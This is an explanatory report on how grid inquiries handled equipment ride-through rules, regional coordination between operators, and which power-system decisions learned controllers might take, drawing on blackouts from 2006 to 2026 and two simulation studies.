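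Relays usually clear a short circuit on a high-voltage line within a twentieth of a second, so the draft would keep a data centre connected through any single ordinary fault, however far the voltage drops.

Frequency curves work the same way. For example, the curve that applied in Texas in 2021 required generators to tolerate less than 59.4 hertz for nine minutes.

Such a curve covers one disturbance at a time. Regulators need separate clauses for how many dips in a row the equipment must survive, how fast a change in frequency it must survive, and how soon it must return to its earlier output. Several large losses happened because a rule lacked one of these clauses.

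### Repeated dips in South Australia

On 28 September 2016, storm damage to transmission lines caused six voltage dips in South Australia in about two minutes. The state's wind turbines rode through the first few, but their control software counted the dips and cut their output once the count passed a preset limit. Output from nine wind farms fell by 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds, which overloaded the link to Victoria.

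A turbine can't deliver all its power during a voltage dip, and the surplus strains or heats its equipment, which was a reason to limit how many dips it would ride through. The Australian Energy Market Operator did not know about the limits because the owners' computer models of the turbines left them out.

Owners changed the settings soon after the blackout, and the operator concluded that the same number of dips would no longer cause the same loss. In 2018 Australia's rule-maker changed the connection standards to specify how many disturbances a new generator must withstand. The minimum is six in five minutes, which matches the number of dips in 2016, but a generator must withstand up to 15 to connect without negotiating this requirement.

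North America's ride-through standard for solar and wind plants, PRC-029-1, also covers repeated disturbances, using a rolling window of ten seconds. Mali and Davis (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, describe a draft exception for plants that connect through certain direct-current links. These links burn off surplus energy in equipment that can absorb only limited heat. Regulators can allow such exceptions safely if they know the limits in advance.

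### Small generators in Great Britain

Many small generators on local networks have loss-of-mains protection, which shuts them down when the local network loses its connection to the main grid. Otherwise they could keep a line live that repair crews believe is dead. The protection relay detects the break indirectly, from a fast change in frequency or a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage wave, but a large disturbance elsewhere can also cause these.

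On 9 August 2019, a lightning strike shifted the voltage wave enough to trip about 150 megawatts of small generators. An offshore wind farm and part of a gas-fired station also dropped out. The frequency then fell faster than 0.125 hertz per second, the limit set on many of the small generators' protection relays, and about 350 megawatts more tripped. A single large loss had become enough to trigger these relays because conventional power stations had closed, leaving less energy stored in spinning machines.

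The two large stations lost 981 megawatts at first, just within the 1,000 megawatts of reserve that the system operator held. Losses from the small generators raised the total to about 1,480 megawatts. Load shedding started only after another unit at the gas-fired station tripped, so the small generators were a contributory cause.

Network companies raised the limit to one hertz per second, sustained for half a second, and paid owners to change their relays. National Grid ESO's *Window One Report* lists 1,933 approved applications in the first round, covering 4,352 megawatts, at a cost of about £6 million, or roughly £3,100 a site and £1,400 a megawatt. The approved applications cover nearly nine times the small generation that had tripped, and their cost is two-thirds of the £9 million that the two large stations' owners paid after the blackout.

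These figures are for approved applications, not completed work, and they cover only the first round. After the fifth round, National Grid ESO's *Window 5 Report* still reported a significant number of outstanding sites. Owners had until September 2022 to comply.

### Overvoltage in Spain and Portugal

The 2025 blackout exposed the upper edge of the curve, because larger Spanish plants and rooftop solar units both disconnected on overvoltage.

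Most of the rooftop units had not broken any ride-through rule. The EU's 2016 connection code requires larger generators to ride through voltage dips, but exempts its smallest class, known as Type A, and leaves most high-voltage requirements to individual countries. The European panel recommended high-voltage ride-through for Type A solar. It also wanted grid companies to check the protection settings of larger plants.

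Spain acted sooner on voltage control. On 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout, it changed its operating procedure so that wind and solar plants could adjust their reactive power in response to voltage. Solar industry associations said in a statement carried by Strategic Energy that the law had not allowed this before. According to slides from EPRI (2025), Spain had long required plants to have the capability but had not used it. Together, these accounts suggest that much of the equipment needed was already installed. The associations expected full implementation to take some months.

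### What Europe had recommended two months earlier

European investigators had already recommended better voltage control after an outage in the Balkans. On 21 June 2024, two 400-kilovolt lines short-circuited to trees 12 minutes apart. Overload relays then tripped three more lines within about half a minute, and the voltage collapsed. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and part of Croatia lost about 3,650 megawatts of load. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025), published on 25 February, contains 12 recommendations, each with an owner and a priority but no deadline.

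| Recommendation | Who had to act | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| R2404: look for a simple indicator of weak voltage stability | ENTSO-E specialists, in a task force still to be formed | Low |
| R2405: review relays that trip overloaded lines | All ENTSO-E members | High |
| R2407: plan enough reactive power for low-voltage situations | The four affected system operators and ENTSO-E experts | High |
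| R2408: investigate automatic switching of reactors and capacitors | All ENTSO-E members | Medium |

The Iberian panel found that the two blackouts had similar causes and amended two of the 2024 recommendations, according to Power Magazine. Judging by their subjects, these were R2404 and R2407. The indicator must now detect rapid voltage changes, and the plans must cover fast overvoltage. The original R2407 dealt only with low voltage, and its national plans were for the four Balkan operators, so it would not have prepared Spain even if all four had complied.

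The Iberian blackout came 62 days after the report, so little can have been done on either recommendation by then. The task force for R2404 did not yet exist in February, and there is no public record of what either group had completed by 28 April.

R2408 was more relevant to Spain. It covered connecting reactors automatically when the voltage was too high, because the Balkan panel thought manual control might be too slow in a collapse. But the panel asked members only to investigate this, and no operator could have automated its reactors in two months. The 2026 panel recommended the automation itself.

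R2405 was given high priority because, as the Balkan panel noted, similar relay settings had contributed to the European grid split of January 2021, more than three years before such settings tripped lines in the Balkans.

### Data centres in Virginia

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, most of them in the area of Dominion, a utility on PJM's grid. On 10 July 2024, a faulty device on a 230-kilovolt line there caused six short circuits as the line's breakers repeatedly reclosed. Relays cleared each one in 42 to 66 milliseconds, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026). Customers' own protection still disconnected about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load, most of it at the third voltage dip.

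NERC's review traced much of the loss to uninterruptible power supplies, the battery systems that run the servers until backup generators start. Like the Australian turbines, many of these systems reacted to repeated voltage dips, switching to backup after three within a minute. A similar event on 17 February 2025 also removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand.

The event of 22 July 2026 was more than twice as large. A conductor pulled out of its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat. Two weeks later, Wharton (2026) presented preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, as did Dominion's engineers. The relays worked as designed and cleared the fault in two to three cycles. The breakers reclosed at once, and again 16 and 21 seconds after the line first opened, each time onto the same fault. Three seconds later,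 2,970 megawatts of load switched to backup power.

That timing would fit a count of dips, but PJM has so far attributed the loss only to "voltage ride-through performance". As in Spain, the first disconnections raised the voltage and led to more, in this case of a second group of data centres drawing 1,099 megawatts. Here, though, the grid was left with too much power instead of too little.

Figures of about 3,000 megawatts, such as the one in Henry's *Large Load Risk*, probably refer to the first group. PJM's total load fell by 3,779 megawatts, and Dominion's fell by 3,869 megawatts, or 22%.

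PJM's readings show that the whole drop had occurred by 07:56:45, but Dominion says the second group dropped off at 07:57:40. High voltage is a plausible explanation for the second loss, but a provisional one until the companies reconcile their records and establish the order of events.

The grid coped well. Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, nearby generators absorbed reactive power, and overvoltage protection disconnected capacitors. Operators connected two reactors, and PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes. The data centres returned within half an hour.

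A larger loss is possible, though. The peak loads of the two main clusters of data centres total more than 6,400 megawatts, although the peaks do not coincide. Operators plan for the loss of any single line, but a fault on one line removed as much load as several large power stations produce.

### The May 2026 alert

On 4 May, 11 weeks before the July event, NERC sent grid owners, planners and operators a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind of warning. The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), followed an earlier one that had shown they generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. Recipients had to acknowledge the new alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August.

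The alert lists seven "Essential Actions". Grid companies should, among other things:

- collect data centres' protection settings and include them in models;
- test new sites before they start normal operation;
- install fault recorders;
- make sure that ordinary faults do not cause data centres to disconnect.

None of the actions is mandatory, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. A company could meet its whole obligation by answering that it had no plans to change its practices and explaining why.

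The alert also did not go to data-centre owners, who control the settings. The fourth item may also have a loophole, since it excludes load reductions that the customer initiates. NERC presumably meant deliberate cuts, because it tells planners in the same item to study how customers' protection responds to faults. But an owner could argue that an automatic switch to backup counts as customer-initiated.

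### Binding rules in late 2026

On 16 July 2026, six days before the large Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads by 31 December (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). PJM quotes the commission's reason, that voluntary timelines did not give enough certainty. NERC planned to publish drafts for comment on 19 August, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Regulatory Affairs news highlights* (2026).

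This first set will cover connection requirements and modelling data. It will not include ride-through, which NERC expects to add in 2027.

| Equipment | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Larger wind and solar plants | EU code requires low-voltage ride-through; high-voltage rules vary by country | PRC-029-1, which FERC approved in 2025 |
| Small generators | EU code has frequency limits but no voltage ride-through; Britain has its own loss-of-mains rules | State and utility rules, mostly based on an engineering standard |
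| Data centres | EU's 2016 code sets voltage and frequency ranges for loads on the transmission grid, but no ride-through of dips | Local rules only; federal ride-through standard expected in 2027 |

NERC is delivering its wider set of standards for solar, wind and battery plants in three parts, and filed the second in November 2025, according to FERC (2026). In Europe, the Iberian panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows its voluntary recommendations.

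Local rules for data centres in North America differ. PJM (2026) lists MISO, ERCOT and the utilities Dominion and AEP as having ride-through requirements. ERCOT told a NERC conference (2026) that its requirements apply to sites of at least 75 megawatts where electronics account for half the demand or more. ERCOT also requires detailed models so it can check whether sites comply, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026).

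The size threshold could matter as much as the ride-through curve. In May, NERC proposed to register sites of 20 megawatts or more, connected at 60 kilovolts or above. By August, NERC had raised the thresholds in its draft to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. About 60 data centres, averaging 25 megawatts each, disconnected in July 2024. If each counted as a separate site, the average one would be covered by the May draft but not by the August draft.

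### Why new equipment repeats the problem

Owners set protection to suit their own equipment. A data centre that switches to backup power protects its servers and burns some diesel, while the grid operator has to deal with the surge in voltage. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thinks the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Their owners can reasonably answer that they bought the backup systems for this purpose and that nobody had told them to use different settings. Power Magazine reports that some Spanish power stations similarly seemed to use manufacturers' default settings for voltage support instead of the full range in the rules.

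Identical settings also make the danger hard to notice until a lot of the equipment is installed. Suppose 60 sites of 25 megawatts each have a 5% chance of disconnecting during a fault. If they disconnect independently, a typical fault removes about 75 megawatts, too little for anyone to notice. If they all have the same settings and are exposed to the same voltage dip, 19 faults in 20 remove nothing and the other removes all 1,500 megawatts. The average loss is the same, but the grid with identical settings can appear safe for years.

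Rules tend to cover the equipment that caused the last problem. NERC's definition of the load loss that planners must avoid excludes load that the customer's own equipment disconnects, so a grid could pass a planning study even if a disturbance would make every data centre in a county disconnect. According to a commentary in Utility Dive, connection studies check whether the grid can supply a new load but not how the load will behave during a disturbance.

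New rules also take effect after much of the equipment is connected. Solar plants in North America began to disconnect during ordinary faults in 2016, and a binding ride-through standard followed nine years later. For data centres the gap should be about three years, from 2024 to 2027. That is an improvement, but the largest loss of data-centre load grew from 1,500 to 3,800 megawatts in the first two of those years. David Souder, who heads system operations at PJM, wants the requirements in place before the load connects.

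A rule covering all equipment above a certain size, whether it produced or consumed power, would mean regulators didn't have to wait for each new type to fail before regulating it. The main objection is that equipment has different physical limits, as with the direct-current links. Regulators could allow exceptions for owners who showed why they needed them. Britain's programme suggests that changing settings afterwards can be cheap, but it took years to reach thousands of small owners.

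Testing each site before it opens would help, although the test has to reproduce the conditions that cause the failure. NERC's alert suggests raising and lowering the voltage by 10% where possible. A single change could reveal a relay whose limit is too tight, but not a counter that acts on the third dip. To find the counter, the grid company needs the settings or a test with several dips in a row.

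## Following up recommendations on visibility and regional coordination

Grid companies often know as little about each other's grids as they do about their customers' protection settings. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force described the North American grid under the heading "One Large, Interconnected Machine", but about 140 control areas ran it in 2003, and operators in most of them could see little beyond their own borders. In 2011 Imperial's operators watched their transformers overload without knowing that a line in Arizona had tripped.

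Inquiries have recommended that companies share more data so that operators can see their neighbours' grids, or that the industry set up a body to watch several grids at once. Such a body helps only if operators act on what it tells them, so it matters whether the body can give orders.

### North America: from advice to orders

NERC, which the industry founded in 1968, wrote voluntary operating rules and had no control room of its own.

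After the western blackouts of 1996, NERC had its regions appoint security coordinators, whose staff watched several companies' grids in real time. NERC later renamed them reliability coordinators. NERC's policies let coordinators give companies orders, but no law required the companies to obey. MISO was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator in 2003, when MISO's own software was out of service. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended clearer authority for coordinators in normal, alert and emergency conditions, better real-time tools, and faster reporting of unplanned outages.

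Coordinators gained firmer authority when NERC's standards became enforceable in 2007. A company must now follow its coordinator's instructions unless it physically cannot or doing so would break the law, endanger people or damage equipment.

After the 2011 blackout, federal investigators told companies to take account of equipment outside their own grids, according to The Electricity Forum's *FERC-NERC blackout report calls for improved planning*. At the time, the coordinator for most of the western grid was part of WECC, which also enforced the standards there. In 2014 WECC split off the coordinator as an independent company, Peak Reliability, to separate coordination from enforcement.

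Peak lasted less than six years. In 2018 California's system operator announced that it would leave and offer the same service more cheaply. Most western companies moved to the California operator or to the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), and Peak closed at the end of 2019, mainly because of its price. The western grid now has four coordinators, and none has as wide a view of it as Peak had.

### Europe: the ship on the Ems

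In November 2006 E.ON Netz, a system operator in northern Germany, had to switch off a high-voltage line over the river Ems so that a new cruise ship could pass underneath. It had agreed with the neighbouring operators, RWE and the Dutch company TenneT, to do this at 01:00 on 5 November. The shipyard then asked to bring this forward by three hours. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed on 3 November but did not tell RWE and TenneT until the evening of the 4th. Traders had already booked the cross-border capacity for that evening, so the operators could no longer reduce the flows.

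E.ON Netz judged from experience, without a calculation, that the grid would stay N-1 secure with the line disconnected, and disconnected it at about 21:38. More power then flowed over a line between its grid and RWE's. RWE had set its relays on that line to trip at a lower current than E.ON Netz's relays at the other end, and E.ON Netz's operators did not know this. At 22:10 they joined two sections of a substation, expecting to reduce the current by about 80 amperes. It rose by 67 amperes instead, RWE's relay tripped the line, and the continental grid split into three.

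UCTE's investigators named poor coordination and a grid that was not N-1 secure as the two main causes. They recommended a platform that would show every operator the state of the whole grid, and this platform became the ENTSO-E Awareness System.

In late 2008 the French and Belgian system operators founded Coreso in Brussels, and a group of central European operators began a similar partnership that became TSCNET in Munich. These centres merged the national grid models, calculated the next day's flows and warned of problems. Membership was voluntary and the centres could only advise.

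In 2016 the European Commission proposed regional centres that could take binding decisions on some tasks. System operators and several governments objected that the centres would give orders while national operators remained responsible for any blackout. The 2019 law was a compromise. Regional coordination centres, which took over in July 2022, issue "coordinated actions" on cross-border capacity and security analysis. A system operator must carry these out unless doing so would breach its own security limits, and must give reasons if it refuses. On their other tasks, the centres make recommendations, which an operator may decline with a justification. Coreso, one of the centres, counts 15 coordination tasks in all.

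| Body | Active | Orders or advice |
|---|---|---|
| NERC as a voluntary council | 1968 to 2006 | Advice |
| Security coordinators, later reliability coordinators | Late 1990s to 2007 | Orders on paper, without legal force |
| Reliability coordinators under enforceable standards | Since 2007 | Orders |
| Peak Reliability, western grid except Alberta | 2014 to 2019 | Orders |
| Coreso and the future TSCNET, as voluntary centres | From 2008 | Advice |
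| Regional coordination centres in the EU | Since 2022 | Near-binding on two tasks, advice on the rest |

### What the European centres did on 28 April 2025

According to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), the regional coordination centres checked the Iberian grid before the blackout and found no violation of N-1 security, no conflicting planned outages, and enough generation to meet demand. During the event, the centres and system operators kept in touch by telephone, e-mail and the Awareness System.

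That does not mean the studies were careless, because ordinary contingency analysis models plants' protection and controls poorly. The centres also do most of their work hours ahead and do not direct switching in real time, and the last 78 seconds were too short for anyone to telephone a useful instruction.

A body with a wider view would have been more useful in the preceding half hour, because the 12:19 oscillation involved the whole continent. The Spanish and French operators dealt with it themselves, under a joint procedure that Red Eléctrica (2025) describes as continually updated. Their measures raised the voltage. A third party watching both the oscillations and the voltage might have asked what would replace the lost margin, but no centre had that job.

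Most of the evidence on the centres' performance comes from their own investigation. ENTSO-E lists only one panel member from a coordination centre, SEleNe CC in Greece, which does not serve Spain or Portugal. That avoided a conflict of interest, but no outside engineer has yet published a review of what better regional studies would have found.

### Shared PMU data and oscillation alarms

Ordinary control-room data cannot show an oscillation accurately. The first one in Spain repeated every 1.6 seconds, but in readings taken every four seconds it would appear to repeat about every eight seconds. The second repeated every five seconds and would appear to repeat every 20. A PMU sending 50 readings a second captures about 80 points in each cycle of the first oscillation.

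An oscillation alarm fits a wave to the last minute or so of PMU readings to estimate the damping, which is how quickly the wave dies away. Each swing is about 27% smaller than the last at a damping ratio of 5%, and about 6% larger at minus 1%. At minus 1%, the oscillation doubles in 11 swings, or 55 seconds for the slower Spanish one, so an alarm that needs a full minute of data could arrive after the swing has doubled. A shorter window would be faster but give more false alarms.

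Operators need data from several countries to choose a remedy. If Spain and Germany swing in opposite directions, large parts of the grid are moving against each other, and reducing the flow between them helps. If the swing is strongest around one power station, operators can reduce that station's output instead. An alarm pointing to the plant in Badajoz at 12:03 on 28 April might have let Red Eléctrica keep more exports flowing, which would have kept the voltage lower. That is a guess, because nobody has published a simulation of it.

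A case from the eastern United States shows why companies have to share the data. On 11 January 2019 a control fault at a Florida power station made its output swing by about 200 megawatts every four seconds. Power flows as far as New England swung with it for about 18 minutes. Coordinators could see the oscillation but struggled to tell whose area it came from, and NERC afterwards recommended that they share more PMU data and agree on how to respond.

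Digital Substation lists automatic oscillation detection and more PMUs among the lessons of the Iberian report. These would help with oscillations, but they would probably not have shown the overvoltage in time. A sensor network run by the University of Tennessee picked up a frequency step of about 0.05 hertz in Iberia at 12:30, but EPRI could suggest only that a change of market interval, a reduction in renewable output or a trip might have caused it. A PMU in France gives even less information about the voltage at a transformer near Granada. Red Eléctrica needed readings from inside the plants to know that voltage.

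### Wyoming, November 2025

On 13 November 2025, about 250,000 customers in Wyoming, South Dakota and neighbouring states lost power, some for nine and a half hours. The area lies on the border between two reliability coordinators, SPP and RC West (run by California's system operator). Both could give orders and had spent the morning on the telephone about the outage that started the cascade.

PacifiCorp, the utility that owns the main lines in the area, planned to switch off its 500-kilovolt Aeolus–Clover line at 08:00 for about an hour, but staff for the switching could not arrive until noon. Studies from the day before had found no problem with the outage at 08:00, but forecasts put wind generation over 1,000 megawatts higher at noon. According to WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), the delay therefore moved the outage into conditions that nobody had studied.

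The delay also made it overlap with maintenance at a substation of the Western Area Power Administration. SPP at first refused to allow the overlap because its studies showed a line loaded to 130%. It relented after PacifiCorp agreed to limit its wind farms, and RC West calculated that the farms would have to cut 820 of 3,300 megawatts. Then Western had equipment trouble and put its substation back in service at 11:56. RC West told PacifiCorp it could hold off on the wind cuts.

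The timeline suggests that the missing cuts resulted from a misunderstanding between RC West and PacifiCorp. Everyone knew that the substation was back, but RC West still expected a wind reduction before PacifiCorp opened the line, and PacifiCorp thought it was no longer needed. News From The States instead attributes the missing cuts to confusion about whether Western would cancel its work.

PacifiCorp had also raised the threshold of an automatic scheme that trips wind farms if an Aeolus line is lost. Its manual called for this so that planned switching would not trip generators, which staff would then have to reset on site. The change disarmed the scheme at that day's flows. Three control rooms then ran contingency analysis on what they believed was the same grid.

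| Control room | Assumption about the scheme | Result | Why nobody stopped the switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPP | Armed | No problem | The result was wrong for the real grid |
| RC West | Believed it armed, though its software showed no wind farms tripping | Very low voltage, or no solution | About 64 unsolved cases in two months had proved harmless |
| PacifiCorp | Disarmed | No warning | Nobody had enabled the low-voltage alarms since 2020, and 43% of modelled generators had missing or unenforced reactive limits |

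RC West had a correct warning but did not trust it. It asked an engineer for a separate study, and the engineer was not satisfied with the results. At 12:20 RC West called PacifiCorp about "a couple things", asked about a communications failure in Utah, and was told that PacifiCorp still planned to open the line soon. RC West did not intend the call as approval. PacifiCorp opened the line at 12:43:34 without calling again. The voltage at Aeolus fell to 28% of normal in about a third of a second, and within six seconds the grid had lost 4,853 megawatts of generation.

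SPP's result suggests that an armed scheme would have prevented the collapse, but WECC and NERC did not publish a simulation to test this. They also did not count wind generation as a contributing factor, which is fair in that the wind farms' protection worked as designed. However, the switching was unsafe because of the amount of power on the lines, much of it from wind.

The restoration was uncoordinated for about an hour and a half. The data feed from SPP's side had frozen at 12:20, so RC West could not see how far the outage extended and decided it did not need its restoration plan. At 13:00 PacifiCorp re-energised the dead grid of another utility, Black Hills Energy, without telling it. Black Hills did not notice at first, because its screens showed a line as in service whenever the breakers were closed. PacifiCorp also energised a power station where one generator was still connected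 and almost at rest. The grid drove the generator like a motor and damaged it badly, and in June 2026 there was still no date for its return to service. SPP opened a joint call at 14:16. Black Hills lost power again two minutes later, but the work went more smoothly once PacifiCorp joined the call.

WECC and NERC list poor mutual understanding between coordinators and utilities first among the contributing factors. They also report that coordination between the two coordinators "went well", but they base this on discussions with the coordinators themselves. The frozen feed, the differing assumptions and the late joint call are better evidence of how well the two worked together.

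The inquiry's suggestions are not binding, and the most specific changes come from the companies. RC West plans a top-priority alarm for when someone changes the status of an automatic scheme, and a new study when an outage falls behind schedule by, for example, 30 minutes. The outage in this case fell behind by almost five hours. RC West also plans to declare the grid insecure if it cannot resolve an unsolved case within 15 minutes. PacifiCorp wants a new study shortly before it switches any critical line, and a design that does not rely on raising thresholds by hand.

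### Central authority or clear responsibility

Supporters of a stronger central body can point to the border between two coordinators' areas in Wyoming. A single coordinator would have needed only one model of the scheme, would not have relied on a data feed between two offices, and could have led the restoration from the start. Local operators also have reasons to go ahead with planned work that a coordinator does not share, such as a crew that has finally arrived. SPP's first refusal was useful because it kept two risky outages from overlapping for part of the morning.

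The border explains less of the cause, however. PacifiCorp and the Aeolus lines were both in RC West's area, so the misunderstanding at 12:20 could have happened under a single coordinator. RC West already had the power to stop the switching but had no reason it found convincing. In 2011, one coordinator covered nearly the whole western grid and still failed to prevent the blackout.

The opposing argument is that two organisations with overlapping duties may each rely on the other. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one careful control room catches 80% of unsafe switching plans. A second, equally careful and independent, would cut the misses from 20% to 4%. But if each relaxes because the other is checking, and catches only half, together they miss 25%, more than one careful room would miss alone. Something similar may have happened in Wyoming, where PacifiCorp treated the absence of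 an objection as consent. Overlap also makes accountability harder to assign. *Wyoming authorities call on Rocky Mountain Power to explain role* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reports that state authorities put their questions to PacifiCorp's local utility, although two coordinators had also studied the outage.

Giving a coordinator the power to stop an action fits better with local responsibility than letting it take over the switching. The utility would still be responsible for opening the line, but it would need the coordinator's explicit approval, and no reply would count as refusal. Both would first have to confirm the same flow, armed schemes and latest study. This would slow maintenance and would not help in a cascade, but most of the failures in 2006 and 2025 came in the hours when operators still had time for another phone call.

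## Deciding which grid decisions a learned controller could take

How much of a grid decision a learned controller could take over depends on how much time there is to decide, whether operators can undo a wrong action, how much harm it does in the meantime, and how well past records cover the situations the controller would meet. Operators facing a voltage collapse, for example, don't have time for another phone call, as they would when planning a line outage.

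None of the twelve inquiries examined a learned controller, so their evidence is indirect. It comes from what went wrong when relays, ordinary software and people made the decisions such a controller could take.

### Five decisions compared

In the table, a learned adviser is a trained model that recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person.

| Decision | Time available | Can operators undo it? | Harm from a wrong action | Past data | What the inquiries support |
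|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault protection | A fraction of a second | Often, by reclosing the line | Can start a cascade | Plentiful for ordinary faults | Fixed rules |
| Voltage and frequency control | Seconds | Reactors within a minute, disconnected customers more slowly | Large if many devices act at once | Good for normal days, almost none for collapses | Fixed rules, with a learned adviser on settings |
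| Line switching and redispatch (changing which stations generate) | Minutes | Usually, unless a cascade has begun | Can remove N-1 security | Good far from the limits, weak near them | A person with a learned adviser |
| Day-ahead planning | Hours | Yes, until the stations are needed | Mostly money, sometimes a missing power station | The best of the five | Learned forecasts, fixed minimums and a person's approval |
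| Restoration | Minutes between steps | No, a collapsed island starts again | Hours of delay | Almost none | A person with an adviser |

A learned protection relay would have to be extremely reliable. If it judged the state of its line 60 times a second and was wrong once in a billion judgments, it would make about 1.9 billion judgments a year and trip a healthy line about twice a year. A thousand such relays would cause about five false trips a day. Real errors would probably cluster during disturbances, when readings are unfamiliar and a false trip does the most harm.

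Learning is more useful where no fixed limit works. A broken conductor lying on dry ground can draw less current than an ordinary customer, so a normal relay may not detect it. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by a committee of protection engineers, lists neural networks for detecting such faults as an emerging application. Such a detector could start by only raising alarms, since a false alarm does much less harm than a mistaken trip.

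When a grid had to be saved within seconds, simple fixed rules did it, such as disconnecting customers when frequency falls. Spain's safety nets failed in 2025 because nobody had written a rule for high voltage, which is a reason to write one. A trained model could still help planners set the relays by forecasting each hour which feeders will be exporting solar power, so that planners can take those off the load-shedding list. The relays would then act without the model.

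When a decision can take minutes, operators have time to check a recommendation. In 2006, E.ON Netz's operators joined two sections of a substation without a calculation, and the current rose when they had expected it to fall. An adviser that simulated the step first could have warned them. But it could not have predicted that RWE's relay would trip at a lower current unless RWE had shared the setting.

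Errors in a day-ahead forecast usually cost money, because operators can still bring another power station online. A fixed rule could also check any schedule, whether a person or a program made it. EPRI notes that Spain's network plan for 2021 to 2026 called for a minimum number of conventional generators in service at all times, and that it is unclear whether the schedule for 28 April 2025 met that minimum. The evening before, such a rule could have rejected a schedule that fell below it.

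The inquiries do not support letting a learned controller act alone on any of the five decisions as a whole. The best candidate is a narrow part of voltage control, making small changes to generators' reactive output on an ordinary day. A wrong change would move the voltage slightly and show up in the next reading, and a fixed limit could stop the controller from going further. Even this depends on the grid behaving normally. EPRI found that on the morning of the blackout, Spanish voltages were oversensitive to changes in generation, cross-border flows and the operators' own switching. On such a day, a small change may have a large effect.

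### What has run on real grids

System operators have mostly used trained models to forecast. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools in use in Texas. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries will hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible customers will draw, both up to a week ahead. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices, because its existing checks could miss some for more than six months. None of these tools operates grid equipment.

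China has come closer to letting a learned program control the grid. In November 2019, a State Grid company installed a reinforcement-learning program in the control centre of Jiangsu province. According to its developers, it read the state of the grid from the energy management system every five minutes and produced settings to correct voltages and line flows in under a second. They tested it on snapshots of the real grid, which is good evidence that it could handle the problems in those snapshots, but snapshots of a working grid contain no collapses.

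Automation that acts over minutes does not have to be learned. In France, RTE has installed local controllers that relieve overloaded lines by switching equipment or limiting wind output. They calculate each action from a model of the local network, so engineers can check what a controller did against what the calculation should have given. A learned controller for the same job would have to do better than both these controllers and a person.

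### Two controllers tested in simulation

Two papers from 2026 tested learned controllers in Grid2Op, a simulator that RTE developed for research and competitions. It normally advances in five-minute steps and calculates the steady power flow on every line at each step. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it trips and its power moves to other lines.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, put a deterministic safety check, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs, between a trained program and the grid. The program proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line to redirect power. The check simulates the grid one step ahead and blocks the action if any line would exceed its limit. In the version described in most detail, the check then leaves the grid as it is. In a two-level version, the program chooses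 a general goal for the layout of the network, and a separate layer carries it out.

Malik trained the program on a grid with 14 substations, then removed a line at the start of each test. The table gives averages over 20 runs, each lasting up to 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained program alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
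| Trained program with safety check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level program with safety check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The check helped a lot, but the middle row still has overloaded lines because blocking a bad action does not relieve an existing overload. The danger in Ohio in 2003 came from doing nothing, so a controller that fell back on doing nothing would have let the same lines sag into trees.

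Malik also ran the controllers on a larger grid without retraining them. All four versions survived every step. The highest line loading was 88% with the trained program alone and 87% with the full design, so this test does not support the paper's conclusion that the trained program alone is not good enough. The paper also describes its safety check inconsistently and still contains a drafting note about replacing its charts, so its figures should be treated as provisional.

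The check covers only the loading of lines, and Spain's lines were lightly loaded when the voltage rose out of control. It also depends on an accurate model. Before the Wyoming blackout in November 2025, SPP's software wrongly modeled an automatic scheme as armed and showed no problem with opening the line. A safety check using that model would have approved the action. A check using RC West's model, which showed very low voltage or no solution, would have blocked it if it had been designed to treat an unsolved case as unsafe.

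In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, Liu and Tian (2026) trained a program to predict the results of actions. They started from 2,860 simulated moments after one or two lines had failed. From each, they ran the simulator eight times and changed only the next action, which was to do nothing, shift output between power stations, or reconnect a line. Investigators use the same method, counterfactual simulation, to test explanations of a blackout. The program learned from Liu and Tian's 22,880 runs to predict line loadings, further trips and total collapse five steps (about 25 minutes) ahead.

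The controller uses the program to compare all the permitted actions. It ranks actions with no predicted collapse first, breaks ties in favour of those with no predicted cascade, and then picks the one with the lowest line loading. It carries out that action, reads the new state of the grid and starts again. Liu and Tian tested it on 90 episodes kept out of the training data. They compared it with doing nothing and with a reference controller that tried each action in the simulator itself.

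| Result in 90 episodes | Do nothing | Learned controller | Reference using the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total collapses | 48 | 11 | 10 |
| Cascades | 46 | 7 | 6 |
| Average actions per episode | 0 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

Five of the episodes collapsed during the first failure, before any controller could act. That left 43 collapses to prevent, and the learned controller prevented 37. It came within one collapse of the reference while taking half as many actions, which matters on a real grid because each action wears equipment or costs money.

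It also caused no collapse in the 42 episodes that would have ended well anyway. That is encouraging, but with so few trials the true rate of harm could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. A grid operator would want a much lower figure before letting the controller act alone.

In one episode, the controller correctly chose to reconnect a line, which reduced the highest loading to 87%. But it had predicted a loading of 173% for that action and 177% for doing nothing. The controller ranks predictions of collapse and cascade above loading, so those may have determined its choice. An operator who saw only the predicted loadings would have had little reason to follow its advice.

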